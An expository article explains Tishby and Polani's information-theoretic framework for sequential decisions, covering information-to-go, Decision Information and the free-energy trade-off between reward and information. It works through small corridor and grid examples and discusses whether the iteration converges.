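# Tishby and Polani's information theory of decisions and actions

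## Background: decision problems and the measurement of information

The information theory of decisions and actions is a mathematical framework for sequential decision-making that considers both how much reward an agent, animal or machine, earns and how much information it must process to earn it. Naftali Tishby and Daniel Polani introduced the framework in 2011. Their paper, *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, joined the theory of optimal control by trial and reward with Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Tishby (1952–2021) was a computer scientist and computational neuroscientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Polani is a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Hertfordshire.

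Tishby and Polani started from the neuroscientist Joaquín Fuster's description of the perception–action cycle as a "circular flow of information between an organism and its environment". In this cycle, an agent's observations guide its actions, and its actions change what it next observes. They asked in what sense Shannon's measures can describe this flow. A more practical question is how much information processing it takes to carry out an optimal policy. The standard theory finds the behaviour that earns the most reward but leaves out this processing. That is a large omission for living things, because sensors and brains use a significant part of an organism's energy, from blowflies to humans, as *Look-Ahead Relevant Information* (van Dijk and Polani, 2011) points out. A simple organism or a minimal robot may be better off with a slightly worse policy that needs far less information.

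Tishby and Polani wanted a common language for comparing different agents and architectures, biological and artificial. They stated explicitly that they were offering a framework rather than a competitive algorithm, and they did not test it against the best learning methods of the day. The framework's quantities come from the two theories below.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a task as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s'|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s', and the expected reward R(s,a,s') for that transition. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The agent in the chapter has no memory and could in principle see the whole state, but it remains open how much of the state its policy uses.

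Value-to-go, Q(s,a), is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Write V(s) for the same total before the agent has picked its action. The two quantities define each other:

Q(s,a) = Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + V(s')]

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

Substituting one line into the other gives the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It expresses the value of a state in terms of the next reward and the values of the states one step away, which avoids averaging over every possible future.

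Take an agent standing next to its goal, with a reward of −1 for every time step until it arrives. Its policy moves it into the goal with probability 3/4 and leaves it standing still with probability 1/4. Then V = −1 + V/4, so V = −4/3. A computer can reach the same answer by starting from a guess of 0 and applying the right-hand side again and again: −1, −1.25, −1.31, and so on towards −1.33. To find the best policy, one computes the values for the current policy, shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest Q, and repeats until nothing changes. (Tishby and Polani assume that total reward converges, and so do without the discount factor that many treatments apply to later rewards.)

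### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it:

H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

The mutual information between X and Y is the average number of bits by which observing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. If a witness reports the flip of a fair coin and is right three times in four, uncertainty about the flip falls from 1 bit to 0.81, so the report conveys 0.19 bits. Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero only when they are independent.

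KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

D[p‖q] = Σₓ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q is the average extra code length needed to describe outcomes of p with a code built for q. A code built for a fair coin uses 1 bit per flip. For a coin that favours heads three to one, 0.81 bits would be enough, so using the fair coin's code adds 0.19 bits per flip. The divergence changes if p and q are swapped. A code built for the biased coin adds 0.21 bits per flip when used on the fair one. If q gives zero probability to something that can happen under p, the divergence is infinite.

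The figure of 0.19 appears twice because mutual information is an average KL divergence between a listener's beliefs after and before an observation. The witness's report moves the listener from even odds to three to one, and the divergence between those two beliefs is 0.19 bits. Tishby and Polani build their information cost from divergences of this kind, with a fixed reference distribution, the prior, in place of the earlier belief.

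### Rate-distortion theory

Shannon's theory also covers compression that loses detail, as when a recording drops sounds that listeners would hardly notice. Let x be a message and c the codeword that stands for it, and let a distortion function d(x,c) give the harm done by replacing x with c. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, summarise the classical result. The fewest bits per message that keep average distortion at or below D are

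R(D) = min I(X;C), over all coding rules p(c|x) whose average distortion is at most D.

The curve R(D) falls as D rises, because a coder who tolerates more error can send fewer bits. Rates below one bit per message are averages over long blocks of messages, since no one can send a fraction of a bit on its own.

To find a point on the curve, one replaces the limit on distortion with a weight β and minimises I(X;C) + β × (average distortion). The solution is an exponential rule for choosing codewords, which concentrates probability on those with low distortion as β grows. With information in natural units (divide by ln 2, about 0.69, to get bits), the slope of the curve at that point is −β. The rule for choosing codewords depends on how often each codeword occurs overall, which in turn depends on the rule.

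The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm deals with this circularity by alternating two steps:

1. Hold the coding rule fixed and compute the overall frequency of each codeword, q(c) = Σₓ p(x) p(c|x).
2. Hold those frequencies fixed and compute the coding rule, p(c|x) = q(c) exp(−β d(x,c)) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.

Neither step can raise the quantity being minimized. For a given rule, the true frequencies are the reference distribution with the smallest KL divergence from it, and for given frequencies, the exponential rule is the best one. Because the quantity is convex, it has no local minima other than the global one, and alternating the two steps converges to that minimum. But the algorithm takes the set of codewords as given, and Tishby and colleagues note that searching for the best codewords at the same time generally has no unique solution.

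### Relevant information: one decision at a time

For an agent, a natural distortion function comes from its choice of actions, because facts about the world matter to it only so far as they can guide what it does. Polani, Martinetz and Kim (2001), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for the Quantification of Relevance*, proposed measuring this relevance in bits. Their method finds the best actions in each state, has the agent choose among them with equal probability, and computes the mutual information I(S;A) between state and action. If the same action is best in every state, the agent doesn't need to observe the state, and the mutual information is zero. It equals the entropy of the state when every state requires a different action, because the agent must then identify the state completely.

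*Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, by Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues (2006), described and repaired two faults in the measure. The first was that it did not reflect the size of the stakes. A quiz contestant who faces two doors, one hiding 100,000 units and the other nothing, needs 1 bit to choose correctly. If the losing door hides 99,999 units instead, the measure is still 1 bit, although hardly anyone would go to any trouble over the difference. The second fault was that the measure could include information that was not needed. Suppose there are two equally likely states, that only action 1 is best in one of them, and that actions 1 and 2 are equally good in the other. Choosing evenly among the best actions requires 0.31 bits, but always taking action 1 earns just as much and requires no information.

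In the repaired definition, relevant information is the least mutual information between state and action that allows a given level of value, counted for a single decision. To compute it, one minimises

I(S;A) − β E[U(S,A)]

where U(s,a) is the utility of action a in state s and E denotes the average. This is the rate-distortion problem with the names changed. The state is the message, the action is the codeword, and lost reward is the distortion. The Blahut–Arimoto steps carry over as they stand, with π(a|s) proportional to p(a) exp(β U(s,a)). Decision theory has an older notion with a confusingly similar name, the value of information, which is the gain in utility from knowing something. For the contestant with an empty second door, that value is 50,000 units, the difference between a sure win and a guess. Relevant information gives the amount needed, 1 bit, and its unit stays the same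 whatever the prize.

The smallest useful example has two equally likely states and two actions, with reward 1 for the action that matches the state and 0 for the other. By symmetry, the best policy uses both actions equally often, so the exponential rule selects the matching action with probability e^β/(1 + e^β). Because the rewards are 1 and 0, this probability is also the expected reward.

| β | Expected reward | Information (bits) |
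|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 1 |

The alternating algorithm finds these policies even when the initial guess is lopsided. At β = 1, if the initial guess is that action 1 makes up 80% of all choices, the first round lowers that share to 76%, the second lowers it to 71%, and later rounds move it towards 50%.

Increasing expected reward by a given amount takes more information when the reward is already near its maximum. The first 0.16 bits raise expected reward by 0.23 over guessing, while raising it from 0.95 to 1 takes another 0.28 bits.

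These numbers lie on the rate-distortion curve of a fair coin. Let D be the probability of a wrong action, which is 1 minus the expected reward, and let h(D) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. Given the action, uncertainty about the state equals uncertainty about whether the action was a mistake. That uncertainty is at most h(D) on average, so under any policy with error rate D, the action must carry at least 1 − h(D) bits about the state. The policy above errs equally often in both states and attains this minimum. The minimum information rate is therefore R(D) = 1 − h(D) for error rates up to one half, the standard formula for compressing fair coin flips when a fraction D of them may be wrong.

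The reduction in information can be much larger in a less symmetrical problem. Polani and colleagues modelled a colony of cells that reproduces if it reaches 100 cells. At each step the colony stakes some of its cells on growth. The staked cells double in number with probability 0.4 and otherwise die, while the number of cells held back falls by a fixed proportion. When that proportion is one half, the best strategy succeeds with probability 0.28, averaged over starting sizes, and needs 4.84 bits about the colony's size for each decision. A strategy with a success probability about 0.01 lower needs only 1.73 bits. Strategies that use almost no information still succeed with probability 0.20.

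The colony seeks long-term reward, so its utility U(s,a) is the value-to-go Q(s,a) from the Bellman equation. These utilities change whenever the policy does, unlike the fixed distortion function in ordinary rate-distortion theory. Polani and colleagues therefore alternated between recomputing the values and re-solving the trade-off. The procedure converged in every case they tried, though they had no proof that it always would.

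However, they counted reward to the end of the game but information for only one decision. An early choice can change which decisions come later, and some of those require much more information than others. Van Dijk and Polani showed this with an agent that jumps from west to east across a grid 40 cells long, where falling into water is penalised ten times as heavily as an ordinary jump. One safe route runs over dry land, where jumps land where the agent aims and several actions are usually equally good. Two other routes run over lily pads, where half of all jumps land a cell off course and only one action is ever right. All three routes earn the same reward if the agent plays them well. An agent that minimised information one decision at a time was as likely to take the northern lily pads as the dry land beside them.

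When van Dijk and Polani also counted the information that later decisions were expected to need, the agent took the land route whenever it could. Its average intake fell by 25%, from 1.04 to 0.78 bits per step, with no loss of reward, but it had to take in more information during the first five steps, while it was choosing where to cross. The advantage of looking ahead shrank as they relaxed the performance requirement, and at the tightest limits on information the look-ahead method did slightly worse than the simpler one, so it is a useful heuristic rather than an exact solution. They took its recursive form from Tishby and Polani's information-to-go, which counts information over the whole future of the agent and its environment.

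## Information-to-go: the information cost of a course of action

### Action sequences as codes

Tishby and Polani arrived at information-to-go by comparing a sequence of actions to a message in binary code. If every junction in a maze is replaced with a roundabout, a driver only ever has two options, to take the next exit or to carry on round. Taking the exit can be written as 1 and carrying on as 0, so the first exit is 1, the second is 01, the third is 001, and a route through the maze is a string of bits. The same method works for any task, because a choice among many options can be broken into a series of choices between two.

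If every move has its intended effect, these strings behave like a code. A string and a starting point determine where the driver ends up. The string for a trip from A to B, followed by the string for a trip from B to C, is a string for the trip from A to C. The length of the shortest string between any two places is the least number of binary decisions that the trip requires. Unlike in an ordinary code, the meaning of a bit depends on where the driver is when it comes up.

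The analogy fails when moves are noisy. If the car sometimes skids past its exit, a string of decisions determines only the probability of each possible route. The analogy also fails for tasks with no end point, such as staying alive or accumulating wealth. Tishby and Polani dealt with both problems by replacing the length of the string with an expected number of bits.

Another difficulty is that Shannon's coding theorems are asymptotic. They describe averages over very long blocks of messages, while a run through a maze may take only a few steps. To get around this, Tishby and Polani suggested imagining either that the agent restarts the task endlessly or that it shares its processing capacity among many separate decision processes, so that only the average use matters. They expected either interpretation to give tight bounds but left the question to future work. Information-to-go therefore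 has an exact definition, but the claim that it measures the capacity an agent needs for a single short task is still a conjecture.

### The definition and its recursion

Suppose that the agent is in state sₜ and has chosen action aₜ. What follows is a random sequence of states and actions. Information-to-go is the KL divergence between the actual distribution of that sequence and a prior in which every item is independent of the others:

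ℑ(sₜ,aₜ) = E log₂ [ p(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂, … | sₜ, aₜ) / ( p̂(sₜ₊₁) π̂(aₜ₊₁) p̂(sₜ₊₂) π̂(aₜ₊₂) … ) ]

E averages over all the futures that the policy and the environment can produce. Information-to-go is therefore the average number of extra bits needed to describe the agent's future with a code built for the prior.

The recursion takes three steps to derive:

1. Because the next state depends only on the current state and action, the numerator is a product: p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) × π(aₜ₊₁|sₜ₊₁) × p(sₜ₊₂|sₜ₊₁,aₜ₊₁) and so on.
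2. Each factor in the numerator has a matching factor in the prior, so the logarithm of the whole ratio is a sum of logarithms of small ratios, two for each time step.
3. Everything after the first two logarithms is the original expression again, started one step later. Its average is therefore the information-to-go of the next state and action.

Writing s' and a' for the next state and action, this gives

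ℑ(s,a) = Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) Σₐ' π(a'|s') [ log₂ p(s'|s,a)/p̂(s') + log₂ π(a'|s')/π̂(a') + ℑ(s',a') ]

This has the same form as the Bellman equation, with the two logarithms in the place of the reward.

The logarithm of π(a'|s')/π̂(a') is the decision term. Its average is zero in a state where the agent behaves exactly as the prior predicts, and grows as the agent's behaviour in that state differs more from the prior. The logarithm of p(s'|s,a)/p̂(s') is the environment term, which compares the probability of the next state, given the current state and action, with its probability under the prior. Either term can be negative for a single action or next state. If the prior gives an action probability 1/2 and the agent takes it with probability 1/4 in the current state, the decision term is −1 bit when the agent takes that action. Averaged over the possible actions or next states, each term is a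 KL divergence and cannot be negative.

### The choice of priors

All of these numbers depend on the prior. If the prior were a complete model of the agent and its environment, information-to-go would be zero. Tishby and Polani chose a prior that assumes very little. It treats all states as equally likely at every step, and it gives each action the probability that the policy would give it on average over those states:

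p̂(s) = 1/|S|

π̂(a) = Σₛ π(a|s) p̂(s)

where |S| is the number of states. With this choice, the decision term averaged over all states equals the mutual information between state and action, which is the quantity that relevant information minimises for a single decision.

The environment term averages log₂|S| minus the entropy of the next state. It measures how predictable the next state is from the current state and action together, so it is largest when the result is certain and zero when every state is equally likely to come next. Tishby and Polani describe it as the information that the environment processes in responding to the agent. They also call it a soft version of controllability, the control engineer's term for the ability to steer a system into a desired state. This second description can mislead, because the term can be high even when the action makes no difference. On a moving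 walkway that carries the agent forward whatever it does, the next position is certain, so the term is at its maximum even though the agent controls nothing.

Tishby and Polani also considered a stricter prior, which takes its probabilities for each future state and action from the process itself. Information-to-go then becomes the number of bits saved by describing the whole future jointly instead of item by item. They left priors that respect the transition probabilities to later work.

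### A corridor of five cells

A small example shows what the two terms measure. Five cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent can move one cell left or right, its moves never fail, and it takes the shortest path to the goal.

| | Goal in cell 5 | Goal in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | right everywhere | right in cells 1 and 2, left in cells 4 and 5 |
| Prior probability of "right" | 1 | 1/2 |
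| Decision term, per decision | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Environment term, per transition | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Steps from cell 1 to the goal | 4 | 2 |
| Information-to-go from cell 1, up to the goal | 9.29 bits | 5.64 bits |

With the goal at the end of the corridor, every cell requires the same action, so the prior predicts each decision perfectly and the agent doesn't need to know its position. The agent needs one bit to know which side of the goal it is on when the goal is in the middle. The environment term is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, per move in both corridors, because each move leads with certainty to one cell and the prior gives that cell a probability of one fifth. The total for the middle goal is two transitions at 2.32 bits each plus one bit for decisions, because the agent's first action is part of the starting point and is not counted.

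The figure of exactly 1 bit depends on the policy in the goal cell, which is arbitrary because the agent's action has no effect there. The action prior averages the policy over all five cells, including the goal, so it is even only if the policy in the goal cell is also an even split. If the policy there were "right", the prior probability of "right" would be 3/5, and in every other cell a move to the right would require 0.74 bits and a move to the left 1.32 bits.

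A different prior can remove the cost altogether. Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, gave the agent a memory of its previous state and action and counted only the further information that it needs from the current state to choose its next action. They used directed information, a version of mutual information for sequences in which an action can depend on past and present states but never on future ones. Their quantity also obeys a Bellman-type recursion:

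ℑ_T(s,a) = I(S';A'|s,a) + E[ℑ_T(s',a')]

Here T is the time at which the count ends, and the prior for the next action depends on the previous state and action. In the corridor, an agent that remembers where it was and which way it moved already knows where it is now. Its information cost is therefore 0 bits per decision for either goal, and there is no environment term for the state transitions. However, this calculation does not count the information cost of the memory itself. Tishby and Polani's prior uses nothing from earlier steps, so the cost includes the agent's knowledge of its side of the goal again at each step, even though the agent cannot have crossed over.

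### What happens at the goal

Many tasks end when the agent reaches a goal. To use the same equations for tasks that end and tasks that do not, Tishby and Polani made the goal an absorbing state, where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of 0 at every further step. This works well for value, because the steps after the goal add nothing to the total reward.

It does not work for information-to-go, because staying in the goal cell is also a transition, and its result is certain. In the corridor, the prior gives the goal cell a probability of one fifth at every time step, including those after the agent has arrived. Taken literally, the definition therefore adds 2.32 bits per step forever, and the sum diverges. If the agent chooses each action equally often at the goal, the recursion there becomes ℑ = 2.32 + ℑ, which no finite number satisfies.

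Tishby and Polani noted that information-to-go generally grows with the length of the future. They applied their recursion to a maze with an absorbing target but gave no separate rule for the information at the target. The total is finite only if the count stops when the agent arrives or after a fixed number of steps.

These two repairs affect the environment term differently. If the count stops at the goal, every step on the way adds 2.32 bits. The term is then 4.64 bits for an agent that walks straight from cell 1 to cell 3 and 9.29 bits for one that turns back once and takes four steps, so it acts as an additional penalty on long routes. If the count always covers ten steps, the term is 23.2 bits for both agents, and also for an agent that never reaches the goal. When moves are deterministic, a fixed horizon therefore makes the environment term the same for all policies, so the term does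 not affect which policy is best.

### Decision Information

*A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2022) raised three objections to information-to-go as a measure of an agent's mental effort. Polani was one of the four authors, so the paper partly revises his earlier work.

Their first objection concerns the uniform prior over states. An agent on its way to a goal visits some states often and others hardly ever, but a uniform prior weights them all equally. Van Dijk and Polani had made the same objection in 2011, using a lily-pad world. The best policy they found with a uniform distribution over cells had an average intake of 0.86 bits per step when calculated with that distribution. Calculated with the frequencies with which the agent actually visited each cell, the policy's intake was 1.07 bits, so the uniform distribution had underestimated the burden by about a fifth.

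Archer and colleagues also objected that information-to-go leaves out the first decision. An agent in cell 2 of the corridor with a middle goal needs one bit to choose correctly, yet the decision part of its information-to-go is zero. This is easy to fix by adding the decision term for the first action and averaging over the actions the policy might choose. Information-to-go and value-to-go combine neatly because both start from a given action.

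The third objection is that information-to-go includes the environment's share, which is no burden on the agent. Tishby and Polani included it deliberately to describe the whole system, and they planned an agent-only calculation as a next step. But a measure of how hard an agent has to think should leave out the environment term, which can be many times larger than the decision term in a large world.

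Archer and colleagues' replacement, Decision Information, keeps only the decision term and starts from a state instead of a state and an action:

ℑ_D(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) [ log₂ π(a|s)/π̂(a) + ℑ_D(s') ]

The action prior π̂(a) is again an average of the policy over states, now weighted by what Archer and colleagues call the live distribution. The agent starts in a random cell other than the goal and follows its policy until it arrives. Each cell's weight is the share of its time the agent spends there on the way, averaged over all starting cells. The goal has no weight, which removes the problem of the irrelevant action there. The sum stays finite as long as the agent's average arrival time is finite, because the agent makes no decisions that count after it arrives.

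Suppose that the goal of the corridor is cell 2. An agent that starts in cell 1 goes right, and an agent that starts in cell 3, 4 or 5 goes left. The prior is therefore 1/4 for "right" and 3/4 for "left". Decision Information is high where the agent must take an action it rarely takes, so the single step from cell 1 requires 2 bits, while each step left requires 0.42 bits and the whole three-step walk from cell 5 requires only 1.25 bits.

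Archer and colleagues found the same pattern on a five-by-five grid, where the agent can move up, down, left or right and takes shortest routes. Going from a corner to the centre requires 5.42 bits, while going from the centre to a corner requires 1.42 bits, although both trips take four steps. They explained the difference by the walls, which stop an agent from overshooting a corner but not the centre.

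The two figures can be checked by hand. When the goal is the centre, the agent needs all four directions equally often, so the prior gives each a probability of 1/4, and a particular sequence of four moves costs 8 bits. But the agent can make two moves one way and two another in six different orders, all equally short, and choosing evenly among them saves log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, which leaves 5.42 bits. When the goal is a corner, the walls change the prior. No cell lies beyond the corner, so only two directions are ever useful, and each has a prior probability of 1/2. Four moves then cost 4 bits, and the same saving leaves 1.42 bits.

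On this grid, the environment term of the original definition would be log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits, for every step. It would add 18.6 bits to each trip to the goal, in either direction, and most of the total would be unrelated to the difficulty of the decisions.

In the supplement to the preprint of *A space of goals*, Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021) misprint the environment term for deterministic moves and a uniform prior as log 1/|S|. It should be log |S|, since the ratio is 1 divided by 1/|S| and a KL divergence cannot be negative. Their conclusion that minimising this term also minimises the number of steps to the goal is right only with the corrected sign and only if the count stops at the goal.

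### Distances that include the cost of deciding

Archer and colleagues wanted a measure of this kind to ask how far apart two places are for an agent that needs to limit its thinking. They defined the distance from one state to another as the expected number of steps plus Decision Information divided by β, under the policy that minimizes this sum. When β is large, only steps matter and the map of the grid looks normal. As β falls, the corners move closer to one another, even though they are the cells farthest apart in steps. An agent that uses little information can still find a corner by drifting along the walls. This depends on the rule that bumping into a wall uses up one step and has no other penalty. Archer and colleagues pointed out that a heavy penalty would push the corners outwards instead.

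If the shortest way from home to the station on an ordinary map passes the bakery, then its first part is also a shortest way to the bakery, and a person can stop there without a detour. Archer and colleagues looked for routes with the same property under their new distance and called them infodesics, after geodesics, the mathematical term for shortest or straightest paths. An infodesic is a sequence of states for which the distances of the separate legs add up exactly to the distance of the whole trip. Few sequences meet this condition exactly, because an agent that acts partly at random may miss any particular state on the way, so in practice they accepted small deviations.

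With moderately tight limits on information, routes often went through the corners, even when the goal was near the middle. Archer and colleagues compared this to the way mountaineers navigate in fog. A walker who heads straight for a hut may miss it without knowing on which side. It is easier to aim well to the east, walk until a fence appears, and then follow it west.

Under very tight limits on information, the distance stops behaving like a true distance, because a detour can be shorter than the direct way. In a seven-by-seven grid with diagonal moves allowed and β = 0.01, one bit counts as much as 100 steps, so the agent uses nearly the same mixture of actions everywhere. Starting in a corner with the goal in an adjacent cell, it makes the correct move with a probability of only 0.016 and otherwise mostly bumps into the walls. The distance for this one-cell trip is 73.9. If the agent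 first heads for the cell diagonally next to the corner and then switches to a second policy for the goal, the total is 10.92, or 85% less.

As Archer and colleagues acknowledged, part of this saving is an accounting error, because Decision Information does not count the information an agent needs to keep track of which of its two policies it is following. They proved that a detour cannot reduce Decision Information when the paths of the two legs meet only at the intermediate stop, because the agent's position then shows which policy applies and a single policy can replace both. For the remaining cases, they proposed adding a switching cost at every decision but did not work out how large it should be.

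## The trade-off between information and value

### Free energy and its equations

Tishby and Polani used information-to-go to pose a constrained problem: among all policies that achieve a given value-to-go, find the one with the least information-to-go. As in rate-distortion theory, they replaced the constraint with a weight, β, and minimised a single combined cost:

F(s,a) = ℑ(s,a) − β Q(s,a)

Tishby and Polani called F the free energy, by analogy with statistical physics. In this analogy, information-to-go corresponds to entropy, value-to-go to energy and β to the inverse of temperature. (The free energy used in physics would be F/β.) They also saw the analogy as a reason to minimise information. Among policies of equal value, the one with the lowest free energy leaves the agent least committed about its future.

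Each state could have its own target for value and therefore its own β, but in practice one chooses a single β for all states, solves the problem, and calculates the resulting value. Archer and colleagues found that a single β gave more useful results than the separate targets they tried, although they had no theoretical explanation.

Since ℑ and Q both obey recursions, F does too. Minimising it over policies gives four equations that must hold together:

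F(s,a) = Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) [ ln p(s'|s,a)/p̂(s') − β R(s,a,s') + Σₐ' π(a'|s') ( ln π(a'|s')/π̂(a') + F(s',a') ) ]

π(a|s) = π̂(a) exp(−F(s,a)) / Z(s)

Z(s) = Σₐ π̂(a) exp(−F(s,a))

π̂(a) = Σₛ π(a|s) p̂(s)

The logarithms are natural, so free energy is in natural units. Tishby and Polani solved the equations by repeating three steps until nothing changed:

1. Hold the policy and the action prior fixed, and recompute F for every state and action from the first equation. This is the Bellman step, with information costs added to the reward.
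2. Hold F and the action prior fixed, and compute a new policy from the exponential rule. This is the Blahut–Arimoto rule for choosing codewords, with F in the place of β times distortion.
3. Average the new policy over all states to get a new action prior. This is the Blahut–Arimoto step that recomputes how often each codeword occurs.

The Bellman step must be inside the loop because the evaluation of an action includes the information that later decisions will require, which changes whenever the policy does.

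### A corridor of three cells

A corridor of three cells is small enough to solve exactly. The goal is the middle cell, and there is a wall at each end. Every step has a reward of −1, including a step into a wall, which leaves the agent where it was. For now, we count only the information used in decisions, including the first, and stop counting at the goal. By symmetry, the action prior is 1/2 for each direction.

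Suppose β = 1 and the iteration starts from F = 0 and an even policy. In cell 1, moving right reaches the goal and moving left hits the wall. After the first round, F is 1 for both moves because the calculation covers only one step, so the policy stays even. In the second round, F is still 1 for moving right but rises to 2 for moving left, since the agent will have to move again. The exponential rule now gives "right" a probability of 0.73. This probability rises to 0.80 and 0.81 in the next two rounds and approaches 0.816 in later ones.

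A little algebra gives the limit for any β. Let G be the free energy in cell 1 before the agent has picked an action. Moving right costs β and ends the trip, while moving left costs β and leaves the agent with G still to pay. At the solution, e^(−G) equals Z for that cell:

e^(−G) = ½ e^(−β) + ½ e^(−β) e^(−G)

The probability of moving towards the goal is the first term's share of the total, which works out as

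P = 1 − e^(−β)/2

The agent needs 1/P steps on average, and each decision takes 1 − h(P) bits, where h is again the entropy of a biased coin.

| β | Probability of moving towards the goal | Expected steps | Information (bits) | Probability if the environment term also counts until arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.23 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
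| 3 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

The first 0.38 bits save about three quarters of a step, and the last 0.15 bits save only 0.03 of a step. In the earlier single decision between two states, β = 1 gave the right action a probability of only 0.73. The agent is more likely to choose the right action in the corridor because a mistake there has a larger penalty. At β = 1, a wrong move adds 1.49 to the free energy, of which 1.23 is for further steps and 0.26 is for the information needed to decide again.

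The last column of the table includes the environment term for each step until the agent reaches the goal. Each move leads with certainty to one cell, to which the prior gives a probability of one third, so the term adds ln 3 per step. This has the same effect as raising β by ln 3, and the probability of moving towards the goal becomes 1 − e^(−β)/6. Even at β = 0, where reward has no weight, the agent moves towards the goal with probability 5/6.

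Tishby and Polani found that the policy in their maze was almost a random walk when β was small. Archer and colleagues wrote that penalizing both the decision and environment terms gives policies that prefer short routes and stay largely goal-directed even under tight limits on information. These reports seem to conflict, but the difference can come from how one counts information at the absorbing goal. If the count stops on arrival, a penalty of ln|S| per step remains when β is zero. In a maze of 100 cells this would be 4.6, enough to make the agent head for the goal quite reliably. With a fixed horizon, or without the environment term, only β drives the agent towards the goal. The near-random walks suggest that the maze simulation used a fixed horizon or left out the environment term, but Tishby and Polani did not specify which.

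### The maze simulation

The chapter's only numerical demonstration is a maze in a small grid world. The agent starts in the lower left corner and has to reach a target in the upper right. It receives a reward of −1 for each step until it arrives.

Tishby and Polani solved the equations for a range of β and plotted value-to-go against information-to-go. The result looks like a rate-distortion curve. At small β the agent wanders until it happens to reach the target, which takes little information but many steps. As β increases, the agent processes more information, its policy becomes less random, and its routes become shorter. The policy keeps some randomness at any finite β, so the agent's possible paths branch out over time and its expected reward is usually lower than the maximum.

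As β grows without limit, the combined iteration selects a policy that earns as much reward as possible and, among all such policies, needs the least information. Ordinary value iteration stops at any policy with the best value, regardless of how much information it needs.

A ring of four cells shows why this matters. An agent opposite the goal can reach it in two steps by going either way round. If it always goes clockwise from there, "clockwise" is the right action in two of the three cells where the agent makes decisions. The prior probability of "clockwise" is then 2/3, and the information needed averages 1.11 bits over the three starting cells. If the agent instead chooses each direction with equal probability in the opposite cell, its routes are just as short, but both directions have a prior probability of 1/2. The move from the opposite cell then needs no information and the move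 from either of the other two needs 1 bit, so the total is 1 bit from every starting cell.

### Does the iteration always converge?

Tishby and Polani reported that the iteration converged to a unique policy for every finite β they tried. They expected a proof could follow the usual one for the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, possibly without guaranteeing uniqueness, and left the proof to a later paper.

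The usual proof does not apply directly. It relies on neither step of the algorithm being able to raise the quantity being minimised. The averaging step normally cannot raise it because the algorithm weights messages in the same way when it computes the codeword frequencies and the objective. Tishby and Polani use a uniform prior over states, but the information term in the free energy weights each state by how often the agent visits it. The prior that minimises this term would weight states by those visits, so replacing it with a uniform average can raise the free energy.

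This happens even in the three-cell corridor. Suppose β = 1, the initial prior gives "right" a probability of 0.9, and each round solves the Bellman part completely before updating the prior. An agent that starts in cell 1 only needs to go right, so this prior suits it well and its free energy is 1.07. As the prior moves towards 1/2, the free energy from cell 1 rises to 1.49, while the free energy from cell 3 falls from 2.90 to 1.49.

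The iteration still converges here. Each round multiplies the distance between the prior and 1/2 by (1 + 2e^(−β))/3, which is 0.58 at β = 1. At β = 0 the factor is 1, and any policy that ignores the agent's position solves the equations, so the solution is unique only when β is above zero. This analysis covers only one corridor and does not settle the question for MDPs in general.

In *Ambiguity aversion and the role of information in decision making and planning*, a one-page abstract for a talk, Tishby stated that the combined problem has a unique global minimum and that the method converges even though the problem is not convex, but he gave no proof there. His recorded lecture *Future Information Minimization as PAC Bayes regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2012) included a "global convergence theorem" but focused on a different version of the problem that penalizes only control.

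### Charging only for control

Tishby developed this version with Jonathan Rubin and Ohad Shamir. It leaves out the environment term and compares the agent's policy with a default policy, ρ(a|s), that stays fixed throughout. As Archer and colleagues set it out, the information cost in each state is

ΔI(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) log [π(a|s)/ρ(a|s)]

When the default is fixed, there is no prior to update. Only the Bellman step and the exponential rule remain, so the mismatch between uniform weights and actual visits disappears.

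A drawback of using a fixed default is that it can count information for decisions that require no knowledge of the state. Archer and colleagues objected that a uniform default does not lower the count when the goal always lies in the same general direction. In the five-cell corridor with the goal at the right-hand end, the averaged prior gives 0 bits for decisions, while a uniform default gives 1 bit per step, or 4 bits for the whole walk.

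Tishby also claimed that the resulting policies are robust to uncertainty about the rewards. The argument uses a PAC-Bayes bound, a result from learning theory that limits how far performance on a sample can differ from true average performance. The possible gap grows with the KL divergence between the learned policy and a prior, and shrinks as the sample grows. An agent that learns its rewards from noisy experience may settle on a policy that only looks good by chance. Staying close to the default limits this risk, so the KL term that penalizes information also protects against overfitting. But the bound requires a prior chosen independently of the data. A fixed default meets this condition, while the averaged prior needs further argument because it depends on the policy, which depends on the estimated rewards.

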